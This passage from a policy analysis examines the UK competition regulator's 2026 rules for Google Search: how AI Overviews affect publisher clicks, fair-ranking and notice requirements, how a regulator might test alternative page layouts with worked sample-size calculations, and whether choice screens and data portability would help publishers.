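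Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers wanted separate figures, but Google argued that users move between the two features and that separate figures would be volatile. Combined figures can mislead. Suppose a site appears 90,000 times in AI Overviews, where 1 percent of appearances lead to a click, and 10,000 times in AI Mode, where 0.4 percent do. Its combined rate is 0.94 percent. If the split changes to 60,000 and 40,000, the combined rate falls to 0.76 percent, although the rate for each feature is unchanged. The publisher might rewrite its articles in response, even though the drop came from Google's design.

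The data also exclude the visits a publisher would have received without the AI answer. A publisher with 1,000 clicks from AI features cannot tell whether it lost 500 visits to them or 5,000. Some respondents asked for measures of the effect on traffic compared with ordinary search, but the CMA did not add them.

### What fair ranking covers

The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, dated June 17, 2026, requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria for organic results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a contract with it, has opted out of AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. It must also judge its own products by the same criteria it applies to equivalent products from other companies.

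The requirement also covers how Google ranks organic results relative to AI features. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* use Google's flights box to illustrate the requirement's limits. Google may fill the box entirely with its own material, but it must apply the same criteria when deciding how high to place it. The table shows which parts of the page each of the two requirements covers.

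| Part of the page | Requirement that applies | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and links in an AI answer | Publisher | Clear, accurate credit and a way to reach the source |
| Choice and order of organic results in an AI answer | Fair ranking | The criteria Google uses |
| Position of an AI answer relative to organic results | Fair ranking | The criteria Google uses |
| Length of an AI answer | Neither sets a limit | Nothing directly |
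| Design of maps and flight boxes | Neither | Nothing; fair ranking covers only their position |
| Advertisements | Neither | Nothing |

Whether the third row limits Google's ability to place its own answer first depends on what counts as an objective criterion. Some respondents wanted standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA considered the ordinary meaning of "objective" clear enough, and told a publisher at a roundtable on the proposal that it had set no thresholds for discrimination. Google can probably keep the AI Overview at the top if it finds that the page is most useful that way, however many visits publishers lose.

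New features are temporarily exempt from equal treatment with competitors' products. The exemption lasts only as long as Google needs to work out where the feature belongs, and no more than six months unless the CMA agrees to extend it. Google wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, but the CMA will allow that only case by case.

### Notice and complaints

Google must give 30 business days' notice of an important ranking change that publishers can respond to, such as a new spam policy, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, lists the new search box of May 2026 as an example of the second kind. Some respondents wanted three to six months' notice of major changes. Google warned that delays could leave users exposed to spam and malware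 for longer.

Publishers can also report that a change is harming a UK market. If at least 50 of them do so within 30 business days of the end of the rollout, Google has 15 business days to pass the details to the CMA. Titles owned by the same company count separately. The CMA might therefore hear about a problem this way about nine weeks after the change took full effect.

The channel excludes complaints about the stated purpose of a change. If Google says a redesign is meant to answer more questions on the results page, it can argue that lost visits reflect that purpose. The CMA can still raise the matter itself. Before the rule takes effect, it plans to discuss policies that have already drawn concerns. Google has suggested its policy on site reputation abuse, its SafeSearch filter and an update to Discover, none of which concerns the placement of AI answers.

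Publishers have stronger rights when a Google employee, rather than an algorithm, penalises their site. Google should normally answer a reconsideration request within 14 business days. If Google manually removes a publisher from its index, the publisher can take the dispute to an outside settlement process.

### Stronger rules for links and placement

Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent and trying designs that preserve a realistic path to the original content. In their data, searches with an AI Overview get 0.38 clicks each, a loss of 0.23. If citations bring 8 percent of the remaining clicks, or about 0.03 per search, doubling citation clicks would recover about an eighth of the loss. Recovering all of it would take almost nine times as many citation clicks as now. More prominent links are still worth having, but they are unlikely to be enough while the answer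 itself satisfies the reader.

Limiting placement could do more, because only top-placed AI Overviews reduced clicks in the experiment. A regulator could require Google to put the first organic result above the AI Overview, or to keep the Overview short enough that the result stays on the first screen. Either rule might recover fewer clicks than expected from the experiment, because Google did not place the Overviews at random.

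Search platforms could also give users a setting that hides generated answers. Few would probably look for it, since hardly any of Agarwal and Sen's participants noticed that the answers were missing. If 5 percent of users switched the answers off and behaved like everyone else, publishers would recover about 5 percent of their lost clicks. But those users may be the ones who already click on links, which would make the gain smaller. Hiding the answer until the user asks for it would recover more clicks, but everyone who wants the answer would need an extra click to see it.

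Another approach lets each publisher decide how its work appears. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026), a submission from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, proposes controls over outcomes that publishers can see. Under one proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a publisher could specify whether Google may quote its text word for word, how much Google may show, and whether it must link back. Publishers could check compliance by looking at the results page, but they cannot see whether Google used an article for grounding. These controls would not stop Google from showing an answer based on other sites.

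### How to test a layout

A regulator can find out which of these designs works by asking Google to show them to randomly chosen users and disclose the results. Google already runs live experiments before it launches features, and the fair-ranking rule does not restrict such tests if they involve a small share of UK traffic. The CMA can use its information powers to demand the results.

The regulator should choose, or at least approve, the alternative layout, because Google could otherwise compare its own design with a bad one. The test should assign each person, rather than each search, to one layout, so that people have time to get used to it. Both sides should also know the conditions for success before they see any test results. Here are example conditions for a layout that puts the first organic result above the AI Overview.

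| Outcome | Measure | Condition for adopting the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Share of searches with a click to an outside website | At least 2 percentage points higher |
| Accuracy | Share of set questions answered correctly | No more than 2 points lower |
| Time | Average time to answer a set question | Less than 1 second longer |
| Satisfaction | Survey rating, and how often people come back | No meaningful fall |

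In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 28 percent of searches with a visible AI Overview led to an outside click, compared with 46 percent when the extension hid it. A rise of 2 points, from 28 to 30 percent, would recover about a ninth of that gap. If the regulator treats this as the smallest effect worth detecting, it can work out the sample size with a standard formula:

searches per group = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

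Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The test needs 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0004, or about 8,070 searches per group.

About 8,000 searches per group would be enough if each came from a different person. But in the experiment, each person made about 98 searches in two weeks, about 41 of which triggered an AI Overview. One person's searches resemble each other, so 41 from one person give the regulator less information than 41 from different people. If the correlation between one person's searches is 0.1, the test needs 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 times as many searches, or about 40,000 per group from roughly 1,000 people. With a correlation of 0.2, it would need almost 1,800 people per group. Google's records would show which correlation is closer.

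Measuring accuracy requires a separate panel, because nobody knows what answer an ordinary user was looking for. Suppose volunteers answer 80 percent of set questions correctly on the current page. To rule out a fall of more than 2 percentage points, the test needs about 6,270 answers per group. That means about 1,760 people per group if each answers five questions and the correlation between one person's answers is again 0.1. The same panel could rule out a one-second delay if answer times have a standard deviation of about 20 seconds. The panel would be more than three times the size of Agarwal and Sen's sample, but a regulator could afford it and the cost would be trivial for Google. Phones and desktop computers would each need a full sample, since their layouts differ.

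The limit on time shows why the regulator has to settle the trade-off between publishers' revenue and users' time first. Suppose the new layout produces two more visits per 100 searches, each worth 8 cents to a publisher, and adds one second to every search. Publishers gain 16 cents and users lose 100 seconds, so publishers gain $5.76 for each hour users lose. If users' time is worth at least the British minimum wage, which is far higher, the new layout would do more harm than good on this calculation. The calculation leaves out later subscriptions and any articles that would otherwise go unwritten. The regulator has to decide how much those are worth before it knows which layout that decision would favour.

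The test should run for months to let habits form, and Google should repeat it after major redesigns. The 15 days' notice of a significant change is too short for a new test, so Google would have to run the test before deciding to launch the change.

### Objections to regulating the page

The CMA shares Google's worry about officials designing products. A test that layouts must pass weakens this worry, because Google can propose any layout that meets the regulator's conditions. Google doesn't have to put organic results first if it finds another design that sends readers to websites.

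Google also argues that strict rules could make answers slower or worse, and that its closest AI competitors would not face them. A layout test can measure whether answers get slower or worse. The argument about competitors is harder to answer, because readers who find Google's page less convenient may switch to a chatbot that sends even fewer people to websites. A rule that applies only to Google should therefore slow the page as little as possible.

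A participant at the CMA's roundtable cited research suggesting that specialised search services could compete less if a search engine guaranteed them visits. Publishers might also have less reason to improve if a rule reserved space for them. Requiring Google to show the most relevant organic result first would avoid most of this problem, because publishers would still compete for that position.

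Rules about position may soon be out of date because they do not fit AI Mode or agents that send summaries. The CMA tried to prepare for this by telling Google to define the scope of its opt-out controls by what a service does, not by its name. A test can also adapt if it counts visits per completed task, so that ten questions in one conversation count the same as ten searches on the same subject. But its target would probably have to change, since a layout cannot restore visits that people no longer need to finish the task.

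### Whether more competition would serve publishers better

Some critics think the CMA should have concentrated on Google's market power. On June 17 it also imposed a data-portability requirement. *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to provide free tools that let people transfer their search data to companies they authorise. According to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*, the companies could be rewards platforms or businesses that offer personalised discounts. The requirement may help consumers, but it does little for publishers and gives rival search engines data only from people who take the trouble to transfer it.

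The CMA may also require choice screens. In September, the CMA (2026) proposed that people choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, with a reminder every year. The list would include AI assistants that meet the criteria. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that the list would have 12 places and that users of Chrome on desktop computers and iPhones could not skip the screen. The CMA consulted on the proposal until October 9 and expects to decide by the end of the year.

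Cooper and Arnao doubt that these measures will change much. They cite research that choice screens in the European Union reduced the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2 percent, and that businesses struggle to use the data consumers transfer. They would restrict Google's payments to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. They also want data-sharing rules that would give competitors the search data they need to improve their results, and syndication rules that would let competitors show Google's results on their own pages. The consumer group Which? (2026) likewise asked for more data sharing and an examination of distribution deals, along with fair ranking across the whole results page.

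The CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) says that some further measures overlap with action in the United States and the European Union, and that the CMA was assessing what those cases meant for Britain. Waiting avoids conflicting orders to the same company but leaves the default payments untouched.

Stronger competition would help publishers bargain, since they would lose less by refusing Google's terms. But search engines mainly compete for users, and if users prefer quick answers, competition could lead to more of them.

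Choice screens would probably have a small effect on visits at first. Suppose they moved 2 percent of Google's searches to engines without AI answers. If AI Overviews have removed 16 of every 100 clicks, those searches would produce about 19 percent more clicks than now (16 ÷ 84), raising total search visits by about 0.4 percent. A new layout that recovered only a tenth of the lost clicks would raise them by 1.9 percent. If the same people moved to chatbots instead, publishers would probably lose visits, since ChatGPT leads people to websites much less often than Google does.

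The CMA's choice-screen proposal partly addresses this risk, because any service on the list would have to credit publishers' content and let people reach the source easily. The rules on opt-outs, engagement data and fair ranking would still apply only to Google.
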